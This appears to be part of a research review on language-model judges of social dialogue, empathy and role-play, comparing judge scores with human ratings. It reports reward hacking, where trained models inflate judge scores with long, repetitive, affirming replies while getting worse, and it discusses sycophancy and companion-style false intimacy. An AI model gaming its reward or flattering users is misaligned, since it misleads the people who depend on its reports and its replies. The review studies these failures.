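GPT-4 scored the fully trained model only 0.18 points below the GPT-4 agent, but people scored it 0.96 points below. The gaps differ because GPT-4 scored the trained model 1.42 points higher than people did, and the GPT-4 agent only 0.64 points higher. Wang, Yu and colleagues say that the GPT-4 judge overestimates agents trained for social interaction, although their abstract also says that the 7B model reached the GPT-4 agent's level.

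Small samples make both differences uncertain. On a larger set of 140 conversations, which people did not rate, GPT-4's scores put the trained model 0.58 points behind, so the near tie was partly luck. The 0.96-point difference in people's scores could also be due to chance (p = 0.21), and the study does not test whether the overestimate grew significantly.

People did see the model improve. Their average score rose by 1.40 points from the untrained to the fully trained model, while GPT-4's rose by 2.46. The improvement in goal completion just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the overall score clearly improved. People also rated the trained model higher on believability, relationship and social rules, although GPT-4's scores on those qualities were not used to choose the training conversations. GPT-4's goal scores were therefore useful for training, even though they exaggerated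 the improvement.

### How training picks up a judge's errors

In a hypothetical set of eight conversations about the antique chair, people would give two a 4, two a 5, two a 6 and two a 7. In one conversation at each score, the buyer ends by warmly declaring that everyone got a great deal. People give no credit for this, but the judge adds 2 points.

| People's score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
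| Judge's score, plain ending | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Judge's score, warm ending | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Across all eight conversations, people's average score is 5.5 and the judge's is 6.5. If we keep only the four that the judge scored highest (9, 8, 7 and 7), people's average rises to 6.25 and the judge's to 7.75. These four contain better bargaining, but three of them also have the warm ending, compared with half of the original eight. A model that copies them faithfully will learn both the bargaining and the warm ending. It will improve by 0.75 points according to people and 1.25 according to the judge, so the judge's overestimate will grow from 1 point to 1.5.

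This happens only when the errors depend on something the model can learn. If the judge had added the 2 points at random, the selected conversations would still be overrated, but the trained model would have no pattern to learn from them. The overestimate on its new conversations would fall back to 1 point.

In *SOTOPIA-π*, cloning raised the judge's overestimate from 0.36 to 1.27, and adding self-reinforcement raised it by only another 0.15. The judge overrated GPT-4's own play by much less, so a simple bias toward GPT-4's style does not explain the increase. Perhaps a small model learns GPT-4's style more easily than its bargaining skill, and the judge scores style too highly.

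People's scores for the GPT-3.5 partner fit that explanation. When GPT-3.5 faced the GPT-4 agent, people gave GPT-4 5.25 and GPT-3.5 3.64. When it faced the fully trained model, they gave the trained model 4.29 and GPT-3.5 5.55. Wang, Yu and colleagues take the partner's higher scores as a sign that the two sides were reaching agreements that satisfied both. The trained model may also have been conceding too much, and a judge biased toward friendly agreements would overrate it for doing so, but nobody has tested this.

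### When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

In reward hacking, a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, found a severe case. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to predict the next remark in everyday conversations written by people. A judge compared each prediction with the real remark.

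Gandhi and colleagues first checked possible judges against human ratings of 50 samples. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations with the human ratings of only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, even after extensive prompt work. The 95% confidence interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56. They dropped those two qualities and trained on two others, similarity of meaning and completeness of information, where Claude's correlations were above 0.5.

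Claude was too expensive to use in training, so another copy of Qwen2.5-3B did the judging. Its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5, but they could still agree poorly with people's. If Qwen's scores correlated with Claude's at exactly 0.5, and Claude's with people's at 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's scores and people's could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

During training, the judge's scores rose steadily, to about 1.4 out of 2 for a model that answered directly and 1.8 for one that reasoned first, but both models became worse at predicting what people had really said. The average log-probability they gave to the real remarks fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 for the direct model and −10.2 for the reasoning model.

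Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which. The original model won 36.5% of the comparisons, and neither judge-trained model won any. Gandhi and colleagues also trained models on the human remarks without a judge. These won 47.25% without reasoning and 49.75% with it, close to the 50% expected if annotators couldn't tell their replies from the real ones.

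The judge-trained models learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier remarks word for word, ask needless questions and keep affirming what the other speaker said. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses. When Gandhi and colleagues added filters and a reward for suitable length, the models found other ways to raise their scores. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge, so a stronger judge might have slowed the problem, but the researchers did not train against one.

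A stronger judge did not prevent reward hacking in *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). One model played both characters in SOTOPIA, and GPT-5 scored them on all seven dimensions. The researchers had to start from a model fine-tuned on good conversations, withhold credit from remarks that GPT-5 found unnatural or badly formed, and stop training early. Without these measures, they write, training "fails easily due to severe reward hacking". They attribute much of this to giving one score at the end, which lets a poor remark earn credit because the conversation turned out well. Reward hacking also occurred in the party game Werewolf, where the reward depended only on which side won, so a judge's errors are not the only cause. They report that the trained model improved, but this result also relies on GPT-5's scores.

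### Did richer rewards close the gap?

Yu and colleagues designed Sotopia-RL to give more detailed feedback. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates how much each remark contributed to the outcome. A remark's reward is its contribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the final score. If the chair buyer scores 8 out of 10 on his goal, a decisive offer with a contribution of 1 gets a reward of 8, and a minor remark with a contribution of 0.25 gets 2. GPT-4o does the same for relationship and knowledge, and the researchers rescale and average the three rewards.

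They then train a reward model to predict these values from the conversation up to that point, because the outcome isn't known until the conversation ends. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 possible replies at a given point, and training makes it more likely to produce those that the reward model scores above the group's average. They hope that rewarding the agent for three qualities will make it harder to exploit errors in the scores for any one of them.

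The human evaluation does not show that the gap closed. GPT-4o overrated the full Sotopia-RL agent by about half a point more than it overrated the retrained SOTOPIA-π agent or an agent trained on the goal reward alone. Adding the other two rewards raised GPT-4o's average score by 0.60 points and the human average by 0.09. But 28 conversations per agent could be too few to detect a real gain in the human scores. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error on the 0.09-point difference would be about 1.3 points.

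Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there was no reward hacking, mainly because the agent also did better with five different partners and five different judges. All five judges scored the full version higher than the goal-only version, by 0.56 to 0.90 points. This rules out a trick that works only on GPT-4o, but not one that works on language models in general. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), which trains on the average score of several judges, acknowledges that averaging does not remove biases that all the judges share.

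Length could be one such bias, since some judges favour longer replies. The full Sotopia-RL agent averaged 76.5 words per remark, compared with 51.8 for the goal-only agent and 35.5 for SOTOPIA-π. People playing SOTOPIA's hard tasks wrote far less than any of these agents. Yu and colleagues present the agent's longer remarks as evidence that training had not reduced it to short, formulaic replies. The agent also became worse at keeping secrets, which was not part of its reward. It averaged −0.61 on secrets across all tasks, compared with −0.09 for a model that had only copied GPT-4o's conversations.

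### Checking the result instead of the conversation

Another approach is to check what the characters agreed to do. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 180 scenarios in which a program can check this. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch, and only Maya knows whether she can attend. If she can present and only wants someone to check her slides, "Don't worry, I'll take over" is the wrong plan, even though it sounds kind. After talking, each character separately records the plan. The program checks that the two records match and meet both characters' private conditions, and a judge checks that the conversation supports what they recorded.

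Across thirteen models, 36% of the conversations that a judge rated 8 or higher for goal completion failed this combined test. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 versus 9.54) but passed only 52.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini. Part of that gap came from the judge's half of the test; on the program's check alone, Luna passed 73.8% of the time and Gemini 87.1%.

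Kang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on these results, with 80% of the reward coming from the program and 20% from a judge. The share of conversations passing both checks rose from 20.4% to 28.3%. Most of the improvement was on the check that still depends on a judge, where the pass rate rose from 25.8% to 35.4%. The pass rate on the program's check rose only from 49.6% to 52.9%, or 8 more successes in 240 attempts. In a small blind comparison of 24 pairs, two experts found the trained agent more helpful in 8 and the original more helpful in 5.

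## Which qualities of a conversation can judges score, and which do they misread?

A judge's mistakes do the most damage in training when they follow a pattern that an agent can learn, so it matters which qualities a judge misreads. The best judges come close to experts at identifying what someone did in a conversation, such as giving advice or inviting the other person to say more. They are much less reliable at telling whether a reply dismisses someone's feelings. In conversations among several people, they tend to prefer remarks that sound like an AI assistant.

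### Judging empathy one question at a time

The strongest favourable evidence comes from conversations about personal problems. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 conversations from each of four datasets. Empathetic Dialogues has short exchanges between crowdworkers, EPITOME has replies to posts on Reddit's mental health forums, Perceived Empathy has written replies to strangers who described a difficulty, and Lend an Ear has four-minute chats about trouble at work. People wrote the supportive replies in all 200 conversations. Each dataset has its own rating scheme, with 21 questions in total across the four.

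Three experts answered the questions independently. Two are senior communications professors, the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them, and all three are authors of the paper. Kumar and colleagues then gave the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with a description of each scheme and three expert-scored examples. The three models performed similarly, so the main results use Gemini's ratings. Most of the crowdworker ratings came with the datasets.

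Median agreement over the 21 questions, measured by weighted kappa with squared weights, was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. The table shows ten of the questions.

| What the raters had to judge | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to elaborate | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
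| Exploring their experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Communicating understanding ("interpretations") | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
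| Empathy overall | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The medians slightly overstate Gemini's reliability relative to the experts', because the experts' 0.58 measures agreement between two individuals, while Gemini's 0.60 measures its agreement with the median of three people. If experts' scores correlate with each other at 0.58, a fourth, equally reliable expert would correlate with the average of the three at about 0.68. By that rough calculation, Gemini is somewhat less reliable than a fourth expert, but still much closer to the experts than the crowdworkers are.

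The 21 questions also overlap. For eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, an expert's answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variance in their answer. A reply that makes someone feel "validated" will usually also make them feel "affirmed" and "seen", so good agreement on all three is closer to one success than to three.

### Why some questions are easier than others

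Agreement is highest on qualities that raters can identify from specific words. For example, a reply encourages elaboration if it asks the person to say more, and it gives advice if it suggests something to do. When Coach Ray asks Ana which chapter she will open tomorrow, raters can see that he is steering her towards a task without knowing his motives.

"Interpretations" is harder to score. Raters must decide whether a reply communicates an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings strongly, weakly or not at all. One Reddit reply included the phrase "Being alone is difficult", which the experts counted as weak understanding because it restated the person's situation. The crowdworker rated the same reply as strong, pointing instead to a sentence about reconnecting with an old friend.

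Kumar and colleagues think such questions invite guesses about what the writer intended. Another possible cause is that one expert read the question about interpretations differently from the other two, since one pair of experts agreed at 0.62 and the other two pairs at only 0.26 and 0.29. When two of three people agree, the median stays close to their scores, which may be how Gemini reached 0.59 on a question that seemed to divide the experts. A clearer definition might have removed much of the disagreement. The experts had received only a brief overview of the schemes, whereas trained raters have reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 on a related measure of comforting conversations.

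Gemini was poor at judging whether supporters dismissed emotions, with a kappa of 0.17 compared with 0.49 between experts on the same conversations. If dismissive replies were rare, a few mistakes could have lowered Gemini's kappa a lot, but the same would be true of the experts' kappa. Dismissal can also sound friendly. In one chat, the supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". Experts found this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others read it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration or demonstrating understanding.

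A developer who wants to know whether Coach Ray is too harsh would care about dismissal more than almost anything else on the list. Gemini's good median is little evidence of whether it would detect that he is dismissive.

The single broad question about empathy also produced less agreement than most of the narrow ones, with 0.35 for Gemini and 0.53 between experts. Gemini had trouble with relevance too, although it seems easy to tell from the text whether a reply is on topic. Its kappa with the experts was 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the crowdworkers.

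### Experts, crowdworkers and the person with the problem

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the cases where the experts found a Lend an Ear reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give credit for good intentions, while experts look at what the reply says.

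Gemini's ratings agreed more with the experts' than with the crowdworkers', where the median kappa was 0.30. Bavaresco and colleagues had found the opposite across their datasets, with models correlating better with non-experts. The prompt could explain the difference, because it included three conversations scored by experts, which gave Gemini some indication of the experts' standard.

The people asking for help applied yet another standard. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues compared the support-seekers' own ratings with those of outside raters. The median kappa was 0.33 for crowdworkers and only 0.11 for experts. Crowdworkers may have agreed more because they, like the support-seekers, tended to give generous scores. Even so, a judge that follows the experts closely could be a poor guide to how Ana felt when she read Coach Ray's reply.

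### Conversations among several people

*Style over Substance* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for social dialogue with more than two participants, where a judge has to follow whose turn it is, keep several personas apart and assess talk that has no fixed aim. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with human judgments at kappas of only about 0.11 to 0.17. If the task were a choice between two equally common answers, that would mean agreeing with people 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

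To find out why, Samanta and colleagues used stress tests and controlled ablations, which change one feature of the material or method at a time. They conclude that the judges act as "style classifiers". The judges could detect extreme topic drift but preferred remarks in the style of an AI assistant to natural dialogue.

Suppose three flatmates are deciding what to cook, and Ben asks Ana whether she still doesn't eat meat. "Since Tuesday, yes" is a natural answer. "Great question! I'd be happy to share some vegetarian options for everyone" is polite, complete and on topic, but hardly anyone talks to a flatmate like that. A judge with the bias that Samanta and colleagues describe would tend to choose the second answer. It would still reject a sudden remark about tax law, because that is easy to recognise as off topic without following who is speaking to whom.

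Training could make this bias worse. Gandhi and colleagues' models learned from a judge to give long replies, needless questions and constant affirmation, which are habits of an overeager assistant. *Style Outweighs Substance* describes a similar problem in evaluations of AI assistants, where judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

Judges and the models they rate may also share a standard for how a good assistant sounds. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, 25 models answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Its broadest trait was responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to a request, structures its answer and engages with the user. Models' self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with judges' ratings of their actual responses, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The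 correlation with judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The difference between the two correlations is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but this evidence is tentative because it comes from one uncorrected test on 25 models.

### Is it enough that people can see the behaviour?

If visible evidence explains why judges do well on advice and badly on natural conversation, other studies should show the same pattern. The study of 25 models partly tests this. In it, 151 people and three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated responses on five qualities. People and judges agreed much better on guardedness (how cautious a model is) than on deference (here, staying within the request and withholding judgment). Readers can see a warning or a refusal, but they must think of what a model could have said to notice that it withheld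 an opinion.

Noise in the human ratings complicates the comparison. People agreed only modestly on single responses, and even their averages for each model were imprecise. The reliability figures in the table below estimate how closely a second set of similar ratings would reproduce those averages. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability roughly estimates what the correlation would be if the human scores had no noise.

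| Quality | Correlation between people and judges | Reliability of people's averages | Correlation without human noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

These correlations compare people's averages for each model with the judges' averages over all 2,500 responses. Deference still has the weakest correlation after the correction, so noise in the human ratings does not fully explain why judges and people disagree about it. But with only 25 models, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.59 for deference and from 0.18 to 0.84 for guardedness.

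Judges risk relying on visible features, and they seem to have relied on length more heavily than people did when scoring verbosity. In this study, verbosity means unrequested material, such as disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, so a long answer isn't verbose if the question needs one. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while people's correlated at only 0.44.

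Raters can recognise a quality such as guardedness even when counting phrases fails to measure it. The researcher counted phrases that signal refusal, but people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded. People and judges must have based their agreement on something other than stock phrases. Visible behaviour seems to help a judge, as long as the rubric specifies which behaviour counts and the judge does not score an easier feature instead.

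### Flattery and false intimacy

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can be broken down into specific acts. *EUDAIMONIA* does this in a code of conduct for AI systems, written with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. The code prohibits unsolicited praise and agreeing with users' claims even when those claims are wrong. It also covers harms associated with AI companions, such as inventing a daily routine, claiming to have feelings, offering to replace human relationships when a user is distressed, and using hooks to keep the conversation going.

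Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each reply broke a particular rule, and it agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. Its 86.7% agreement and kappa of 0.71 imply chance agreement of about 54%. Neither "violation" nor "no violation" can therefore have been rare, so lopsided labels don't explain the high agreement.

How the researchers chose the conversations probably helped. They started with real messages to ChatGPT from WildChat, a public dataset, and kept those where three models in succession, the last being Claude Opus 4.6, found a violation in the reply. Claude then decided which rules each message could lead other models to break. If Claude fails to recognise some kind of manipulation, messages that provoke it are unlikely to enter the benchmark, and checking the messages that were kept can't reveal the omission.

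The researchers also had models rewrite some messages to make violations easier to observe, and 647 of the 969 opening messages are these rewrites. Real conversations probably contain more borderline cases.

Some rules also require more judgment than others. If Ana says her teacher failed her out of spite and Coach Ray calls Ana the most gifted student he has ever met, he is plainly flattering her. If he replies that the teacher sounds unfair, the judge has to decide whether Ana's claim is doubtful and whether sympathy amounts to agreement. A single kappa for all nine rules could combine very good agreement on flattery with poor agreement on deference.

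Replacing Claude as the judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the ranking of the 26 tested models (rank correlation of at least 0.96). The ranking therefore does not depend much on which of the three is the judge, but all three could misjudge deference in the same way.

Most of the benchmark consists of opening messages and single replies, but some harms develop over a conversation. The researchers therefore added 229 WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule. Models violated the rules more often in these conversations, though the overall trends across models were similar. Judges still assessed one reply at a time. The test would not cover a user who slowly stops seeing friends over several months, a case in which no single reply might look seriously wrong.

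### Yes or no, or one to five?

The *EUDAIMONIA* judge answered yes-or-no questions, so the format may matter more than the quality being judged. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared the two formats on a dataset called UPHELD. Professional scriptwriters wrote conversations about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. At each point in a conversation, a model wrote its own version of the next turn. Five people then scored whether it matched the scriptwriter's version in content and in style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue.

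People often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.33. Subasic and colleagues grouped the items by how many of the five people chose the most common score, then checked how often a judge chose it too. The figures in brackets below are corrected for chance, assuming that a guess would be right 20% of the time on the five-point scale and 50% on yes-or-no items.

| Human agreement on the item | Judge using 1 to 5 | Judge using yes or no |
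|---|---|---|
| Two of five people | 34% (0.18) | 75.5% (0.51) |
| Three or four of five | 38% (0.23) | 80% (0.60) |
| All five | 63% (0.54) | 93% (0.86) |

The yes-or-no judge still does better after this correction for chance agreement, but the correction may be too small. If 80% of the correct answers were "no", two raters who each answered "no" 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 75.5% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.23. Also, when the five-point judge answers 4 and people chose 5, the answer counts as a complete disagreement.

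Five people who answer yes or no always produce a majority of at least three, so the items on which only two people agreed must have had graded labels, which the researchers presumably merged for the yes-or-no comparison. Merging a scale into two groups can create its own problems, because the result can depend heavily on where the scale is split. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert's ratings of how accepted a reply would make someone feel with the crowdworkers' ratings. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the same ratings, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where they split the seven-point scale.

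Correlations with people's scores are weaker evidence for yes-or-no questions. On UPHELD, the yes-or-no judge's content scores correlated with people's at 0.40, compared with 0.26 for the five-point judge. The yes-or-no judge also had the higher correlation on Topical-Chat conversations (0.57 versus 0.39), but the lower one on Chatbot Arena conversations (0.32 versus 0.41).

The yes-or-no judge's correlation on UPHELD fell from 0.40 to 0.23 when Subasic and colleagues asked it for an explanation and also changed the question. The original prompt asked whether two turns contained the same information, while the new one asked whether the turn seemed natural and human. On the five-point scale, where the question stayed almost the same, asking for an explanation made little difference.

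On content, a simpler measure did better than either judge, correlating with people's scores at 0.58. It converts each turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculates how similar the lists are. A judge may be an unnecessary expense when raters only need to know whether two passages say the same thing.

Subasic and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict people's scores from all the automatic measures together. The best model on UPHELD, a random forest, reached 0.63 for content and 0.61 for style there, but only 0.23 and 0.04 on the Chatbot Arena conversations. A support vector machine was slightly worse on UPHELD but did better on the Arena conversations, at 0.49 and 0.54.

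Reasonableness was the hardest quality for the judges to score, with correlations with human ratings between 0.00 and 0.13 on UPHELD. Raters found more than 80% of every model's turns reasonable, so there was little variation to predict. But some of the turns raters rejected had the assistant-like style that judges prefer. In one conversation about buying a truck, the scriptwriter's reply suggested a particular truck and asked whether the customer had driven it. The AI's reply was a numbered list of questions about towing, passengers, fuel and budget, and a rater marked it unreasonable.

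The researchers told human raters that excessive wordiness was a valid reason to reject a turn. Giving a judge the same instructions did not make it respond as the raters did. Its correlation for reasonableness was 0.08, slightly lower than the 0.12 it reached with a prompt written for judges.

### Whether a speaker stayed in role

Judges can score even spoken conversation well when the questions are clear. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. Pairs of models talked for one minute in roles such as doctor and patient, or with one partner trying to steer the conversation off topic. Claude Opus 5 then read the transcript and decided whether each speaker had kept to its assigned role, answering yes, partly or no.

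Five human experts watched videos with audio and subtitles and judged whether each of 140 speakers stayed in role. Kim and colleagues counted both "yes" and "partly" as staying in role. Opus 5 matched the experts' majority verdict 89.3% of the time, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did so 85.0% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 77% to 88% of the time.

As with empathy, Kim and colleagues compared the judge with a majority of experts, which gave it the easier comparison. If each expert were right nine times in ten, independently of the others, an additional expert would match the majority of five about 89% of the time, so Opus 5 did about as well as such an expert would. Merging "yes" and "partly" helped, because the experts used "partly" 40% less often than Opus 5 did. On the original three levels, the rank correlation between Opus 5 and the experts was 0.74.

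The same study shows that judges can disagree even about whether a visible act occurred. In one task, a speaker had to ask for permission. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 agreed only 86.2% of the time on whether the speaker had asked, because Sonnet counted more implicit requests. When both found that a pair of speakers had settled on one of two options, they always agreed on which one.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure how naturally or how well a model conducts the conversation. A model could stay in role as a doctor while ignoring everything the patient said. Opus 5 could recognise the role, but Kim and colleagues did not ask it whether the exchange sounded like people talking, so their good result is compatible with Samanta and colleagues' finding.

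### Speakers, training and the choice of conversations

The number of speakers could also explain why judges failed at multi-party dialogue, since each additional person makes it harder to keep track of who knows what and who is answering whom. In *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026), models reached different verdicts on identical claims depending on whether they were asked "Is this statement correct?" or "Is this speaker correct?" Judging a group conversation constantly raises the second kind of question.

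But judges also do poorly with two speakers when the quality is vague. The strongest judge that Gandhi and colleagues tried agreed only weakly with people on style in everyday conversations, and GPT-4 had trouble judging believability in SOTOPIA. Having more speakers probably still makes the task harder. A fair test of this would have the same raters answer the same question about two-person and group conversations on the same subject.

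Rater training explains some of the differences between human groups. Most of the crowdworkers in Kumar and colleagues' study had less guidance than Gemini, which received a detailed prompt and expert-scored examples. But the crowdworkers who rated EPITOME had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. On exploring feelings, they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. On UPHELD, giving the judge the human raters' instructions slightly reduced its agreement. Better instructions may help a judge apply a clear definition, but they can't be relied on to correct a bias toward assistant-like replies.

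The choice of conversations seems a stronger explanation for the contrast between empathy and multi-party dialogue. For three of their datasets, Kumar and colleagues took 20% of the conversations from the top quarter of crowdworkers' scores and 20% from the bottom quarter, which gave them slightly fewer of the extreme, obvious cases than a random sample would contain. But people wrote every reply that Gemini rated, so it never had to choose between a person's awkward attempt at comfort and an AI assistant's smooth sympathy. Its good agreement with experts therefore does not show that it would be free of the bias that Samanta and colleagues found.

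People sometimes like the assistant's style too. Support-seekers in the original Perceived Empathy study often preferred AI-generated replies to human ones. A judge that gives a high score to "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you feel this way" may be rating it as someone who had just asked a stranger for help would, though the same sentence would sound odd between flatmates deciding what to cook.

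## Can a judge tell whether a character is being played well?

Coach Ray shouldn't sound like an AI assistant, so a judge that prefers assistant-like replies could easily misjudge him. The best-known evidence against language models as judges of role-play comes from *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether they could identify which character had spoken a line. The best model was right 68.8% of the time and human volunteers 90.8%, but the volunteers answered different questions from the models. Studies that directly compare role-play scores from models and humans find closer agreement, especially on clear breaches of a role. But many of these studies could not have detected a judge that can't tell good acting from adequate acting.

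### What a judge of role-play scores

Role-play evaluations usually test whether an agent knows what its character should know, talks as the character would, shows the right personality and stays in character. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge a separate five-point rubric for three of these. Knowledge meant not contradicting the character's background, style meant reflecting the character's personality and values in content and tone, and in-character consistency meant never mentioning being a language model or having a prompt. The researchers measured personality separately, by interviewing the agent and scoring its answers on five standard traits, including extraversion.

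The same reply can score well on one of these and badly on another. If Ana asks Coach Ray, a retired army sergeant, where he served and he barks out stories of a career in the navy, his style may be perfect but his biography is wrong. A judge that gives a single overall score has to weigh the two. *TRACE Bench* (2026) warns that fluency, helpfulness, length and theatricality can also influence that score.

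Some early benchmarks avoided judges by counting how many words a reply shared with a reference answer. This method costs little and is repeatable, but a reply can suit the character while sharing few words with the reference. CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, trained a separate model to score replies. CharacterBench, from later that year, was one of many benchmarks that used a language model to score several qualities.

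### Guessing who spoke

Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge must identify who is speaking before it can rate how well a role is played, since otherwise it may blame one character for another's words. In their test, a model is given two turns of dialogue and the identity of the first speaker. It then divides probability among four candidates for the second speaker, each with a written profile. The answer is correct if the real speaker receives the highest probability.

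Most of the items (26,208) come from 771 English novels. Another 1,658, adapted from CharacterEval, come from Chinese screenplays. The remaining 699 come from a *Wired* video series in which an expert explains one subject to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and another expert. For these items, the model has to choose among the five levels.

For the novels and screenplays, Zhou and colleagues chose wrong candidates who resembled the real speaker. Three programs compared the character profiles by meaning, and each selected the one closest to the real speaker's. The researchers then removed replies of fewer than 25 tokens and every item on which Qwen-max, a strong model at the time, gave the right answer a probability above 50%. That left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items.

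The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The volunteers' scores by source are calculated from their individual results.

| | All items | Novels | Screenplays | *Wired* videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 69.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0 | 63.0 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 45.4 | 34.7 |
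| QwQ-32B | 54.0 | 54.3 | 48.0 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 43.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| o3-mini | 41.7 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 47.6 |
| Volunteers, on 50 selected items | 90.8 | 93.0 | 60.0 | 87.5 |

Models that reason before answering generally did better. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 21 points, and QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B by 16. Training Qwen2.5-32B to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning helped much less, raising its score to only 41.4%. Zhou and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently outperform others, but the reasoning model o3-mini barely beat GPT-4o and scored well below GPT-4.1.

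Fine-tuning for role-play made ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro worse at this task. The role-play version scored 38.7% on novels and 34.1% on screenplays, compared with 44.9% and 47.6% for the ordinary version. Learning to play characters doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging them, so this result doesn't tell us whether training a model to recognise characters would help. Showing DeepSeek-V3 five worked examples raised its score on novels from 43.3% to 54.1%.

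Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored twice as high as GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, so the best current models may well score far above 68.8%.

### Did people and models take the same test?

The volunteers were ten undergraduates and ten PhD students. Each had unlimited time to answer 50 questions: 45 from novels, three from screenplays and two from the videos. Zhou and colleagues drew the questions from items that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence, so DeepSeek-R1 would score 0% on them. The paper doesn't report how the other models did on these questions.

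Zhou and colleagues call this choice conservative because people did well even on items that were hard for a model. But an item that misleads a model isn't necessarily hard for a person. Choosing questions that a model answered wrongly with high confidence also tends to exclude lines that several characters could have spoken, since a well-calibrated model would spread its probability across those characters. People would find many of those lines hard too. Human accuracy on the full benchmark could therefore be higher or lower than 90.8%. Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 50 questions would have allowed a direct comparison.

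On the screenplays, the volunteers gave 36 correct answers out of 60, or 60%, almost the same as Gemini's percentage on that part of the benchmark. This is weak evidence that people and Gemini are equally good, because each volunteer saw only three screenplay questions, and those who didn't read Chinese relied on a translation tool.

Filtering also lowered the models' scores. For example, if Gemini would have answered 95% of the removed items correctly, its accuracy on the original pool would be about 88%. So 68.8% is not an estimate of how often a judge correctly identifies the speaker in an ordinary conversation.

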